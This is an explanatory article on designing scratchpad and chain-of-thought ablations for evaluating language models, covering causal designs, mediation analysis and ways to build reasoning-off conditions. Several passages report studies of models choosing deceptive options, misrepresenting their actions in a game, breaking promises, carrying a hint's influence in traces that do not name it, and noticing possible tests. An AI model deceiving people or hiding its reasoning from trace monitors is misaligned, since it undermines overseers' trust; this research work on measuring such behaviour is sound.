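# Designing Scratchpad and Rationale Ablations for AI Evaluation

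## What scratchpads, rationales and ablations are

A scratchpad ablation compares a language model's answers when it can first reason in text with its answers when it can't. The scratchpad is the space where the model can write before it answers, and the text it writes there is its reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought. In machine learning generally, an ablation removes or replaces one component of a system and measures what changes. A rationale, a broader term than trace, is any set of stated reasons for an answer, whether they come before or after it. Related experiments keep the reasons but vary their form or how training treated them.

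### Why written steps can change an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 runs. Each run, called a forward pass, uses the same fixed stack of layers, so the model cannot add layers when a token is hard to predict. It can, though, write more tokens before its answer. These become part of the input to later passes, so the model can use a number it wrote forty tokens ago in the same way as a number in the question.

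*Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with the sum 29 + 57. If each digit is one token, a model that answers directly has to produce the 8 of 86 first. The tens digits, 2 and 5, add up to 7, and the 1 carried from 9 + 7 = 16 makes that 8. The model therefore has to work out the units column, the carry and the tens column in the one pass that produces the first digit.

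With a scratchpad, the same model can write that 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then copy out 86. Each pass only has to do a small piece of the sum, and later passes can read the carry from the text. But a written mistake can also mislead later passes. If the model drops the carry on the first line, it will add 2 and 5 correctly and answer 76. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), describes this as a recurring pattern in long problems, where one early mistake is followed by steps that are consistent with it.

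A large model can do a sum this small in one pass, but a scratchpad helps with longer ones. Nye and colleagues trained models on sums of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten. The models trained to answer directly failed completely on the longer sums, while those trained to use a scratchpad improved steadily with model size.

### From trained scratchpads to models with a switch

Nye and colleagues got their models to use a scratchpad by supervised fine-tuning. This method takes a model that already predicts text and trains it further on chosen examples, each pairing an input with the output the model should give (the target). Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its behaviour, to make the target's tokens more probable. The model learns to imitate working if the targets include it along with the answer, and to answer straight away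 if they contain only the answer.

An 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers alone evaluated 31.8% of polynomials correctly, while one fine-tuned on answers with the working shown got 50.7%. The scratchpad model did worse, however, when Nye and colleagues asked models to predict the output of real Python programs with only 374 programming tasks to train on. It scored 5%, and the model that predicted the output directly scored 10%.

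Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) then dropped the training in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put eight worked examples into the prompt and left the weights unchanged. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM fell from 4.9% to 4.1%, and smaller models generally wrote fluent but illogical chains of thought. On problems that needed only one operation, the largest PaLM scored 94.1% with or without chains of thought.

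A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples too. They added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, which raised a GPT-3 model's accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. They reported no gain on commonsense questions.

On StrategyQA, one of those commonsense sets, the measured effect of reasoning depended on how the experimenters asked for the final answer. With a closing prompt fitted to the answer format, the model scored 12.7% without reasoning and 54.8% with it, a gain of 42 points. With the plain closing words "The answer is", it scored 54.3% without reasoning and 52.3% with it, a loss of two points. Guessing would score about half on these yes-or-no questions, so the 12.7% presumably reflects answers that the scoring rule could not parse. Anyone who saw only the first pair of scores would have credited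 the scratchpad with an effect that came from the prompt.

Reasoning-trained models arrived in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a problem, and a program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. Nobody has to supply worked solutions for the model to copy, and the method can favour any style of working that tends to end in a good score. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, against 12% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o is a standard model in the sense used here, meaning that it follows instructions and will reason in text if prompted, but has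 had no training of this kind.

OpenAI disclosed little about the procedure, but the Chinese company DeepSeek disclosed much more in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It trained R1-Zero from a base model without supervised fine-tuning, and rewarded it only for giving a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right tags. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Over the run, AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens. DeepSeek attributes the growth solely to the model's own adaptation, which is a little too strong, because the company doubled the maximum output length partway through and both length and accuracy jumped at that step.

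R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released R1 by alternating supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* describes four stages: fine-tuning on thousands of conversational examples, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning. The second fine-tuning stage used about 800,000 samples, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey. A reasoning-trained model can therefore differ from its standard relative in much more than reinforcement learning.

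Before hybrid reasoning models, removing the reasoning from a reasoning-trained model usually meant switching to a different model. In *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), Anthropic announced what it called the first hybrid reasoning model on the market, a single model that users could run with or without extended thinking. Users could also set a token budget to limit how many tokens the model used for thinking. Other developers then released their own hybrids. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* that developers usually build these models by adding a "think" or "no think" control token to the prompt and fine-tuning on examples of both.

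The switch has since become less common among the most capable models. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking* lists Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 among the models that reject a request to turn thinking off, while the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 accepts one except at its two highest effort settings. OpenAI likewise refuses a reasoning effort of "none" on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol but still offers it on GPT-6.1 Terra. Neither company returns the raw trace through its programming interface, though Anthropic offers a summary written by a different model. An experimenter who wants both an off switch and a raw trace will therefore often have to use open-weight or older models.

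### What an experimenter can vary

Three variables run through this history, and published comparisons often move more than one of them at a time.

**Access to a scratchpad** is the simplest to vary. The experimenter asks the same model the same questions with room to reason and again in a reasoning-off condition, where the model is meant to answer without a reasoning trace. Kojima and colleagues varied access with a sentence in the prompt. On a hybrid model, the experimenter can use a setting instead.

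**The form of the rationale** covers what the reasoning looks like and where it appears. A model can reason in free prose or produce a structured rationale, which follows a set format such as named fields, numbered steps or JSON (a machine-readable format of labelled values). Wei and colleagues ran an early experiment comparing forms on LaMDA, another Google model. On GSM8K, it scored 6.5% with no reasoning and 14.3% with reasoning in ordinary sentences. It scored 5.4% when the examples in the prompt showed only an equation before the answer, 6.4% when they showed a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and 6.1% when they put the reasoning after the answer. A form that doesn't help on one set of tasks can help on another. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly easier word problems, the equation alone raised the score from 43.2% to 50.1%, and full sentences raised it to 57.9%.

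Form and access are easy to confuse. Asking for JSON with a single answer field changes the format and also removes the scratchpad. If the score drops, the experimenter can't tell which change caused it.

**The training signal on the reasoning tokens** is any influence that training has on the trace. Varying it takes the most compute, because an experimenter has to train two or more versions of a model. Training can influence the trace in two ways. The reward can depend on what the trace contains, which requires trace exposure, meaning that the grader can read the trace. Or the reward can depend on the answer alone, while the weight updates still make every token of a successful attempt more probable, including those in the trace. R1-Zero was trained in the second way, apart from a reward for tags, which DeepSeek weighted equally with the reward for a correct answer. The released R1 combines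 the two. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the helpfulness reward covers only the final summary that the user sees, to reduce interference with the reasoning, but the harmlessness reward also covers the trace. Another reward is based on the proportion of the trace's words that are in the target language. It made the traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance.

### Why evaluators run these experiments

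The most common reason is to interpret a capability score. Wang and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small hybrid model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 2024 AIME. It got 63% right in thinking mode, averaging about 11,400 tokens per answer, and 24% with thinking switched off, averaging about 4,100. The weights were the same in both modes, so readers can learn little about what the model can do from either score without knowing the setting. Even the lower score is partly due to leakage, which is reasoning that appears in the visible answer when thinking is switched off.

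Evaluators also want to know whether deliberation changes a model's conduct as well as its competence. A model with room to reason might recall a safety rule it would otherwise have missed, or it might reason its way to an exception. OpenAI reported that o1-preview, an early version of o1, gave safe responses to 93.4% of a set of difficult harmful prompts, against 71.4% for GPT-4o, and took this as evidence that reasoning makes a model more robust. Reasoning may well have that effect, but OpenAI had also taught o1-preview its safety rules and how to reason about them, so the two models differed in training as well as in access to reasoning. Running o1-preview with and without its trace would have come closer to isolating the effect of deliberation.

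The choice of format matters for AI judges, the models that grade the output of other models. When training R1, DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of responses to produce preference data for the helpfulness reward. It judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled. Whoever sets up such a judge has to decide whether it gives only a verdict, reasons before the verdict, explains the verdict afterward, or fills in a form. Reasons written after a verdict cannot have affected it, because the judge had not yet generated them. This fits the LaMDA result for reasoning after the answer, although that result is for school arithmetic, which is quite different from judging essays. Whether reasoning first improves verdicts should be measured on the judging task itself.

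Finally, developers and auditors increasingly read traces to supervise models, and they need to know how far they can rely on them. When OpenAI decided to hide o1's raw trace from users, it argued that the trace could let the company monitor the model's thinking, "assuming it is faithful and legible". A faithful trace reflects the process that produced the answer. For that reason, OpenAI said it could not train compliance with its policies, or user preferences, into the trace. Cai and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can be fluent and consistent yet have no causal connection to the final answer.

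Reading traces carefully gives only limited evidence of whether a model's answers depend on them. Wei and colleagues examined 50 LaMDA traces that ended in correct answers and found the logic sound in all but one or two (their main text and appendix give different counts). They added that lucky answers would be much more common on multiple-choice questions, and they left open whether the network was "reasoning" at all. Even when a trace is sound, the model might have given the same answer without it. To find out, an experimenter has to ask the question again with the trace removed or altered and see whether the answer changes.

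## Stating the question and choosing the comparison

Removing a trace, altering it, and comparing two differently trained models are three different experiments. Research on honesty shows how easily people can confuse them. The Google DeepMind study *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) found that models recommend the honest option more often if they deliberate first. But *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) found that reasoning-trained models misrepresented their actions in a simple game more than standard models did.

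These results are compatible. The DeepMind team varied how much room the same model had to reason. The game study compared models with different weights, and it notes that reasoning-trained models usually get more training overall. The tasks also differed, and deceiving an opponent can be the rational move in a game.

### Five questions

"Does reasoning matter?" can mean at least five things, each with its own comparison.

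| Question | Arms | What to hold fixed | What the comparison cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does access to a scratchpad change the answer? | One model with a scratchpad and in a reasoning-off condition | Weights, test items, answer format, scoring | Whether the trace's content, its length or the instruction to reason made the difference |
| Does the trace's content matter? | The model's own trace and one of equal length with different or empty content | Weights, question, number of tokens before the answer | How much the model gains from a scratchpad overall |
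| Does more reasoning change the answer? | Several token budgets, assigned by the experimenter | Weights, test items, the way reasoning is stopped | Whether the extra content or the extra computation did the work |
| Does training pressure on traces matter? | Two models trained from one checkpoint, with and without a training signal on the reasoning tokens | Starting weights, training data, number of updates | What a trace contributes to an answer at test time |
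| Does reasoning training matter? | A reasoning-trained model and its closest standard relative | Base model where possible, test items, prompts | Whether the new weights or the longer traces made the difference, unless both models run with and without a scratchpad |

People often use the first comparison to answer the second question. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, objects that asking for a chain of thought changes both the visible text and the amount of computation. A higher score then supports two explanations equally well, that the words matter or that the model just needed more forward passes.

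Wang proposes six arms: a baseline, a change to the content of the trace, a change to the network's internal states, a matched control for each of those changes, and an arm that only adds computation. The experimenter also writes down in advance which pattern of results would support which explanation. In Wang's own tests, the best method varied by task. Intervening on internal states did best on school arithmetic, visible plans did best on questions that combine several documents, and extra computation did best on harder mathematics. The leads over the runner-up were only 1.9 to 3.4 points, so the ranking may not be very stable. Few evaluations need all six arms, but any evaluation can specify in advance how its results will be interpreted.

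For the third question, the experimenter has to assign the amount of reasoning, not just observe it. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) told three models to play a truth-teller, a liar or someone indifferent to the truth. All three models wrote shorter traces as truth-tellers. The instruction to lie lengthened the reasoning, but someone who sorted such transcripts by length would find more lies among the long ones and might conclude that long reasoning makes models lie.

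It also helps to test more than two amounts of thinking. When people hear "some boys play", they usually infer that not all of them do, although the sentence is still literally true if they all do. Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, measured how often Qwen3-8B made this inference. Compared with thinking off, the rate was 37 points higher with a budget of 128 tokens, 5 points higher with 512, 22 points lower with 1,024, and 28 points lower when the model stopped by itself. Anyone who tested a single budget could have reported an effect in either direction. The phrase used to cut the thinking short mentioned limited time, which might have affected the answers, but at 1,024 tokens, cutting it short without that phrase lowered the rate by a similar amount, 24 points.

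### The total effect of access

For a test item i, let Yᵢ(1) be the outcome when the model has a scratchpad and Yᵢ(0) the outcome when it doesn't. The outcome could be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The effect of access on that item is Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0), and the total effect is the average of this difference over all N items:

TE = (1/N) × Σ [Yᵢ(1) − Yᵢ(0)]

Statisticians call Yᵢ(1) and Yᵢ(0) potential outcomes. In a drug trial, researchers can observe only one of the two for each patient, so they have to compare groups. A language model can answer the same question twice with no memory of the first attempt, so the experimenter can use a paired design, running every item in every condition and taking differences item by item. Because software usually picks tokens partly at random, it's better to treat each potential outcome as a probability and estimate it from repeated runs.

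*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 76 of 77 questions from the American law-school admission test with thinking on and 70 with thinking off. Turning thinking on changed six answers from wrong to right and none from right to wrong, so the total effect was 6/77, or 7.8 percentage points. Twenty gains and fourteen losses would have produced the same total effect but would have meant that thinking often did harm, so distinguishing the two cases requires comparing the paired results for each question.

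The total effect also depends on the test's mix of questions. On a larger set of 1,037 questions, thinking raised the same model's score by 2.5 points. The gain was 3.9 points in logical reasoning and 0.2 in reading comprehension, so a test with more reading passages would have shown a smaller benefit from the same scratchpad.

### The trace as a mediator

A mediator is something through which a cause acts on an outcome. *Making Reasoning Matter* (2024) treats the reasoning trace as a mediator between the question and the answer. The question affects the trace, which in turn affects the answer. The question also affects the answer directly, because the model can still read the question when it answers.

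To separate the two routes, write the outcome as Y(x, m), where x is the prompt and m is the trace. A trace is only text, so an experimenter can take one that the model wrote for one prompt and put it after another. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, did this with hints. In one version, they added a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, which was always one the model had not chosen. Let x be the plain prompt and x′ the prompt with the hint, let m and m′ be the traces the model wrote for each, and let Y be the probability of the hinted option. Then:

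- direct effect = Y(x′, m) − Y(x, m), which adds the hint but keeps the old trace
- indirect effect = Y(x, m′) − Y(x, m), which keeps the plain prompt but uses the trace written under the hint

The direct and indirect effects of a hint can fail to add up to its total effect. Suppose Y(x, m) is 0.10, Y(x′, m) is 0.30, Y(x, m′) is 0.40 and Y(x′, m′) is 0.75. The total effect is 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65, but the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30. The remaining 0.15 is an interaction, because the hint has a larger effect when the trace already favors the hinted answer.

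Researchers allocate the remainder differently. *Beyond Surface Structure* (2024) measures the direct effect with the new trace in place, which here gives 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35. Adding the indirect effect of 0.30 gives the total. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), which deals with the steps of AI agents, subtracts the first kind of direct effect from the total and calls everything else mediated, which would be 0.45 here. The trace's share of the effect is 46% under the first convention and 69% under the second, so a published share means little without its formula. An earlier version of the second paper reported, as a check, that its two parts added up to the total. A later version dropped this check because parts defined by subtraction always add up to the total.

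Zaman and Srivastava analyzed traces from three small models, using only traces that a judge model had marked as not mentioning the professor hint. The hint still had an indirect effect on every dataset, which suggests that a trace can carry a hint's influence without naming it. However, the judge caught only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found, so some of these traces probably did name the hint. Two of the paper's other tests gave the same findings on traces containing none of the hint's words, which is reassuring but doesn't check the mediation result itself.

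In an access ablation, the scratchpad arm usually includes an instruction to deliberate, which might change the answer even if the model writes nothing. To measure this effect, an experimenter can add an arm that uses the full reasoning prompt but forces an answer before the first reasoning token.

### Crossing factors to find interactions

A factorial design runs every combination of two or more factors. Suppose an experimenter crosses access to a scratchpad with the price of being honest, and gets these invented rates of honest choices:

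| | No scratchpad | Scratchpad | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty costs $1,000 | 90% | 94% | +4 |
| Honesty costs $100,000 | 60% | 84% | +24 |

The scratchpad's average effect is 14 points, but this describes neither row well, since the effect is 24 points in one and 4 in the other. The interaction is the difference between these effects, 24 − 4 = 20 points. An experimenter who started from the top-left cell and changed one factor at a time would never have run the bottom-right cell. Adding the two separate changes to the top-left score would have predicted 64% there, which is 20 points too low.

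Some of this interaction may come from measuring in percentage points, because a model that is already honest 90% of the time can't improve by 24 points. The contrast is much smaller in relative terms, with the scratchpad removing 40% of the dishonest choices in the top row and 60% in the bottom row.

Interactions can also reverse an effect. In the tests by Kou and colleagues, thinking made Qwen3-8B read "some" more literally, but it also raised the model's accuracy on presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted, by 22 points. A single language-understanding score would have averaged these two effects.

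Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, ran a much larger factorial experiment with 2,304 conditions. A model reads a workplace conversation in which four sources, one of them an analyst, disagree about a number, and then gives its own estimate. The factors include how the analyst presents a claim, which sources agree, and whether they disclose conflicts of interest. The outcome is an index of how far the estimate moves from the other sources' average towards the analyst's figure. If the others average 82% and the analyst says 49%, an estimate of 55% scores (55 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.82.

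When the analyst stood alone, a sound method with statistically impossible figures had almost as much influence as the same method with valid figures. When most sources agreed with the analyst, the presentation hardly mattered. Pradhan and Goley caution that the index becomes less sensitive as agreement grows, because the gap it divides by shrinks, so they base their main conclusions on comparisons within one level of agreement. They also ran models with reasoning on and off, and impossible figures influenced the models in both cases, which suggests that a scratchpad alone doesn't fix the problem.

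Each added factor multiplies the number of cells, and an interaction usually takes a larger sample to detect than an average effect, so it makes sense to cross only the factors that could change the conclusion.

### Choosing an outcome that every arm can produce

Pradhan and Goley also had a judge model check each trace for doubts about the impossible figures. In the easiest of three subject areas, between 12% and 29% of traces contained such doubts, depending on the model. This analysis leaves out GPT-5.4 because OpenAI doesn't expose its raw trace, though the main results include it because the index uses only the final estimate.

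In a scratchpad ablation, the same problem affects a whole arm. Suppose 30 of 100 traces contain a remark that the task might be a test. The reasoning-off arm has no traces, so its rate is zero out of zero, which is undefined. If the experimenter enters it as 0%, the scratchpad appears to raise suspicion by 30 percentage points, even if the model was equally suspicious in both arms. The same problem arises when measuring intentions stated in the traces.

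*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) contains both kinds of measure. Agents make public promises and then act, so the rate of broken promises can be measured from their conduct, without any traces. The finding that, for most models, agents break promises without recognising it comes from the traces, and the authors acknowledge that it misses any reasoning the models did not put into words. Only the first measure could serve as the outcome of an access ablation.

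To study how suspicion of testing affects a model with and without a scratchpad, an experimenter could vary both scratchpad access and visible signs of a test, then measure the model's behavior under all four combinations. If the signs change its behavior only when it has a scratchpad, the scratchpad affects how it responds to being tested.

An outcome can also exist for only some of the responses in an arm. The Gemma model that Morales and colleagues tested occasionally wrote no trace, and it was more likely to write one when told to be untruthful. Comparing trace lengths only among responses with traces therefore means comparing sets of responses that were selected differently. The team analysed whether Gemma wrote a trace and how long the trace was as separate outcomes.

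The experimenter also needs a rule for scoring missing answers. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) counts missing or unreadable answers as failures in its main analysis and excludes them in a second one. The estimated gap is larger under the first rule. The choice can even reverse a result. Suppose a model with a scratchpad runs out of tokens on 10 of 100 questions and gets 72 of the other 90 right. Its score is 72% if the missing answers count as wrong and 80% if they are excluded. If the model scores 75% with reasoning off, the scratchpad lowers the score under the first rule and raises it under the second. The experimenter should fix the rule before seeing the results and report the scores under both.

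### A worked case: deliberation and honesty

Yuan and colleagues chose an outcome they could measure in every arm. Each scenario offers an honest and a deceptive option, labelled A and B in random order, and being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. In the forced condition, the team read the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" immediately after the scenario. In the reasoning condition, they told the model to deliberate for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or set no length, before reading the same probabilities.

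The experiment covered six open-weight models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Olmo 3 families. When forced to answer without deliberating, the models favoured honesty about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty meant giving up more. Models in all three families recommended the honest option more often after deliberating, and longer deliberation generally helped more. Gemini 3 Flash, a reasoning-trained model, was also more honest with reasoning, but changing its thinking level made a negligible difference.

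**Access.** This is good evidence of a total effect on what the models recommend, since the weights and scenarios stayed the same. The paper acknowledges that a model might not follow its own recommendation under real pressure. Testing each condition with the options in both orders also revealed an interaction. The models tended to favour whichever option came last, reasoning weakened that tendency, and the gain in honesty was larger when the deceptive option came last. Honesty rose in nearly every case with either order, so a bias towards the last option cannot account for all of the gain.

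The trace may not account for the whole effect, though. In scenarios where reasoning had changed the answer, the team forced an answer at every sentence boundary, including before the first sentence. The model had often switched to honesty before writing any reasoning, so some of the gain comes from the instruction to deliberate. Hypothetically, if honesty were 80% with a forced answer and no reasoning prompt, 86% with the reasoning prompt and an immediate answer, and 92% after a full trace, the instruction would account for half the gain. The middle condition would take little compute to run on every scenario.

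The team then tested whether a reader could predict the recommendation from the trace. They took equal numbers of honest and deceptive traces from Gemma 3 27B, cut each one just before it revealed the decision, and gave it to Gemini 3 Flash along with the scenario. Gemini identified about 97% of the traces that ended in honesty and about 53% of those that ended in deception. The team considers the second figure no better than chance and concludes that the traces' content can't fully explain the effect.

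Gemini did better than the 53% suggests. With 100 traces of each kind, it would call 53 deceptive traces and only 3 honest ones deceptive, so 53 of its 56 predictions of deception would be right. A rater flipping a coin would call about 50 honest traces deceptive. Gemini evidently predicted deception only when it saw strong signs of it. Some of those signs may have come from the scenario, so the experiment needs a baseline in which the rater sees the scenario alone. In a replication that kept the first 1,000 words of each trace, raters identified 70% to 81% of deceptive endings across three models, but many of those traces probably revealed the decision.

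Predicting an answer from a trace doesn't test whether the trace caused it. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, came closer to a causal test. They fixed a trace up to a given sentence, sampled 50 continuations and counted how many ended in deception. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of deceptive traces contained a sentence that raised the deception rate by more than 30 percentage points. On average, this sentence came about three-fifths of the way through the trace.

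Human readers predicted deception in 26% of cases when they saw the text up to just before such a sentence, and in 79% when they also saw the sentence. Yuan and colleagues cut their traces just before the decision, so they may have removed the most informative content. But the models and tasks differed, and many deceptive traces had no such turning point.

Yuan and colleagues propose a geometric explanation, in which honest answers occupy large, stable regions of the model's internal space and deceptive answers occupy small, fragile ones. On this account, writing tokens moves the model around that space, so it tends to end up at an honest answer. As evidence, they paraphrased the scenario, resampled the trace and added noise to the network's activations, and each change flipped deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

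Resampling alone would produce unequal flip rates, without any special geometry. Suppose a model answers 1,000 scenarios twice under identical conditions, and 80% of its answers are honest each time. Because the total stays the same, about as many answers must flip from honest to deceptive as the other way. If 100 flip in each direction, the flip rate is 100/800 = 12.5% for honest answers and 100/200 = 50% for deceptive ones. The ratio is four to one because honest answers are four times as common. Paraphrasing should behave similarly if the original wording is not unusual. The measured ratio therefore supports the geometric account only if it exceeds the ratio predicted from the base rate.

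This objection applies less to other evidence. The team took equal numbers of traces that switched to honesty and traces that switched to deception, forced an answer after each sentence, and found that runs of honest answers lasted longer than runs of deceptive ones. That is consistent with stable honest regions, but also with traces whose arguments mostly favour honesty.

The most direct test moved in small steps between the final internal states of two traces that had led to the same answer, and checked whether that answer's probability stayed above one half. In Gemma 3 12B, it did so on all 192 honest paths and 161 of 192 deceptive ones. In Olmo 3 7B, it did so on 100% of honest paths and 50% of deceptive ones. But in Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, every path of both kinds passed, and adding noise produced only modest differences between the two kinds. Noise mostly had no significant effect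 on forced answers. The paper suggests that noise needs many reasoning steps to build up, but it could equally act by changing what the model writes. Since models without a clear geometric difference also became more honest, geometry is at best part of the explanation.

Two more arms would help separate the accounts. The first would replace the deliberation with equally long text on an unrelated subject. Most of the gain in honesty should remain if moving through the space is enough, and most should disappear if the arguments matter. The second would use two traces for the same scenario, one that led to honesty and one that led to deception, with both cut before the decision and an answer forced after each. If the answers differ, the content of the trace is affecting the recommendation.

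## Building the condition without reasoning

A model without a scratchpad can often reason somewhere else, so the reasoning-off condition usually takes more care to build than the scratchpad condition. Experimenters commonly tell the model to answer at once, give it an empty thinking block, read its answer probabilities without letting it write, restrict its output to an answer field, or use the provider's thinking setting. All five methods keep the weights the same but change different parts of the input, and most leave the model some room to reason.

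### Instructions, empty blocks and answer probabilities

An instruction to reply with only the answer can be given to any model. Models see such requests often, so the instruction is unlikely to lower the score because it is unusual. But it changes the prompt, and the model may ignore it. A model with hidden thinking can also write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a one-word reply. Choosing a model labeled "non-thinking" doesn't solve this problem either. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a non-thinking release, averaged 9,932 tokens per answer on the 2024 AIME.

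An empty thinking block changes less of the prompt. Hybrid models such as Qwen3 put their reasoning traces between an opening and a closing tag. When a user switches thinking off, the software writes both tags with nothing between them, and the model continues from there. The prompts in the two arms then differ by only four tokens.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, showed how those four tokens take effect. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones within the network, and a small number of them read the empty block while the model writes its reply. The team left the block in the prompt but cut off access to it for the 5% of heads that attend to it most. This shifted Qwen3-8B's internal activations 78% of the way from non-thinking mode to thinking mode. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads shifted the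 activations 3% of the way. The empty block is evidently a signal that the model has learned to follow, and the model can still reason after the closing tag.

Qwen3's training included both modes. An empty block is an unusual input for a reasoning-trained model without such training, and a low score might partly reflect that. Broken output is a warning sign, though it can appear even in a mode the developer supports. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, tested the hybrid model MiniCPM4.1-8B on competition mathematics. With thinking off, it got 18% right and 32% of its responses were highly repetitive, compared with 58% and 0.4% with thinking on. If every repetitive response with thinking off was wrong, the others were right 26% of the time (18/68). Repetition could then explain about 8 points of the 40-point gap, or less if the model mostly repeated itself on problems it would have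 failed anyway.

To prefill a block, experimenters also need an interface that lets them write the start of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Migration guide* mentions restrictions on prefilling for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.

Reading answer probabilities is the only one of the five methods that rules out leakage, because the model writes nothing. Yuan and colleagues used it for their forced choices between "A" and "B". It suits questions with a short list of possible answers, but it can mislead if the model would normally have started its reply with something else. Suppose the next token is "A" with probability 0.03, "B" with probability 0.01, and something like "Let" the rest of the time. Rescaling the two options to add up to one gives "A" 75%, based on only 4% of the model's probability. Ending the prompt with "The answer is" in both arms usually helps, and the experimenter should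 report how much probability fell on the permitted answers.

Providers may make token probabilities available in only one arm of the experiment. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for them unless the reasoning effort is "none". An experimenter could read probabilities with reasoning off but would have to sample answers with reasoning on. Sampling in both arms avoids the mismatch.

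### Answer-only output schemas

A schema is a format that software imposes on a model's output. In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) used schemas to build both arms of an access ablation. Each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. Moghe and Chin ran DeepSeek V3.2, a hybrid model, with its thinking mode off. In one arm, the model returned JSON with a single field for the grid, while in the other, the JSON also had a reasoning field before the grid, and they prompted the model to use that field.

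The model solved 15.5% of 400 puzzles without the reasoning field and 30.0% with it. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 9.75 to 19.25 percentage points. Requiring JSON can reduce accuracy considerably on some tasks, but this effect should largely cancel out because both conditions returned JSON.

A schema controls only the visible reply, so a model with hidden thinking can still reason before filling in the first field. A long answer also gives the model some room to compute. ARC grids, for example, have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, so the model could fill in an easy region first and use it to work out the rest. In an answer-only arm, the model comes closest to answering in one step when the answer is a single letter or number.

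### Provider settings that are off and settings that are only light

A provider's off switch for reasoning is convenient, and the developer has presumably prepared the model to work in that mode. Many models, however, only have a setting that reduces reasoning. The table draws on late-2026 documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI and the hosting company Tinfoil, and on Google Cloud documentation for the older Gemini 3 models. The entry for Gemini 3 Flash comes from Google's *Gemini が考えています*, a Japanese page for developers.

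| Models | Lightest option | Is thinking off? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 | Lower effort | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | "between_tools" | Only the thinking before the response, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5 | "disabled" | Yes, at high effort or below |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | Lower effort | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | "none" | Yes |
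| Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Lower thinking level | No |
| Gemini 3 Flash | "minimal" | Probably, but the model may still think |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, gpt-oss | Lower effort | No |

Effort and thinking are different controls. Anthropic describes effort as setting how thorough Claude is with every response, so lowering it can change the answer as well as the reasoning trace. Anthropic also limits when thinking can be switched off, so if the scratchpad arm runs at maximum effort, the reasoning-off arm can't match it, and the comparison changes two settings at once. Running both arms at high effort avoids this. Comparing light settings across providers is even riskier, because "low" can mean very different amounts of reasoning.

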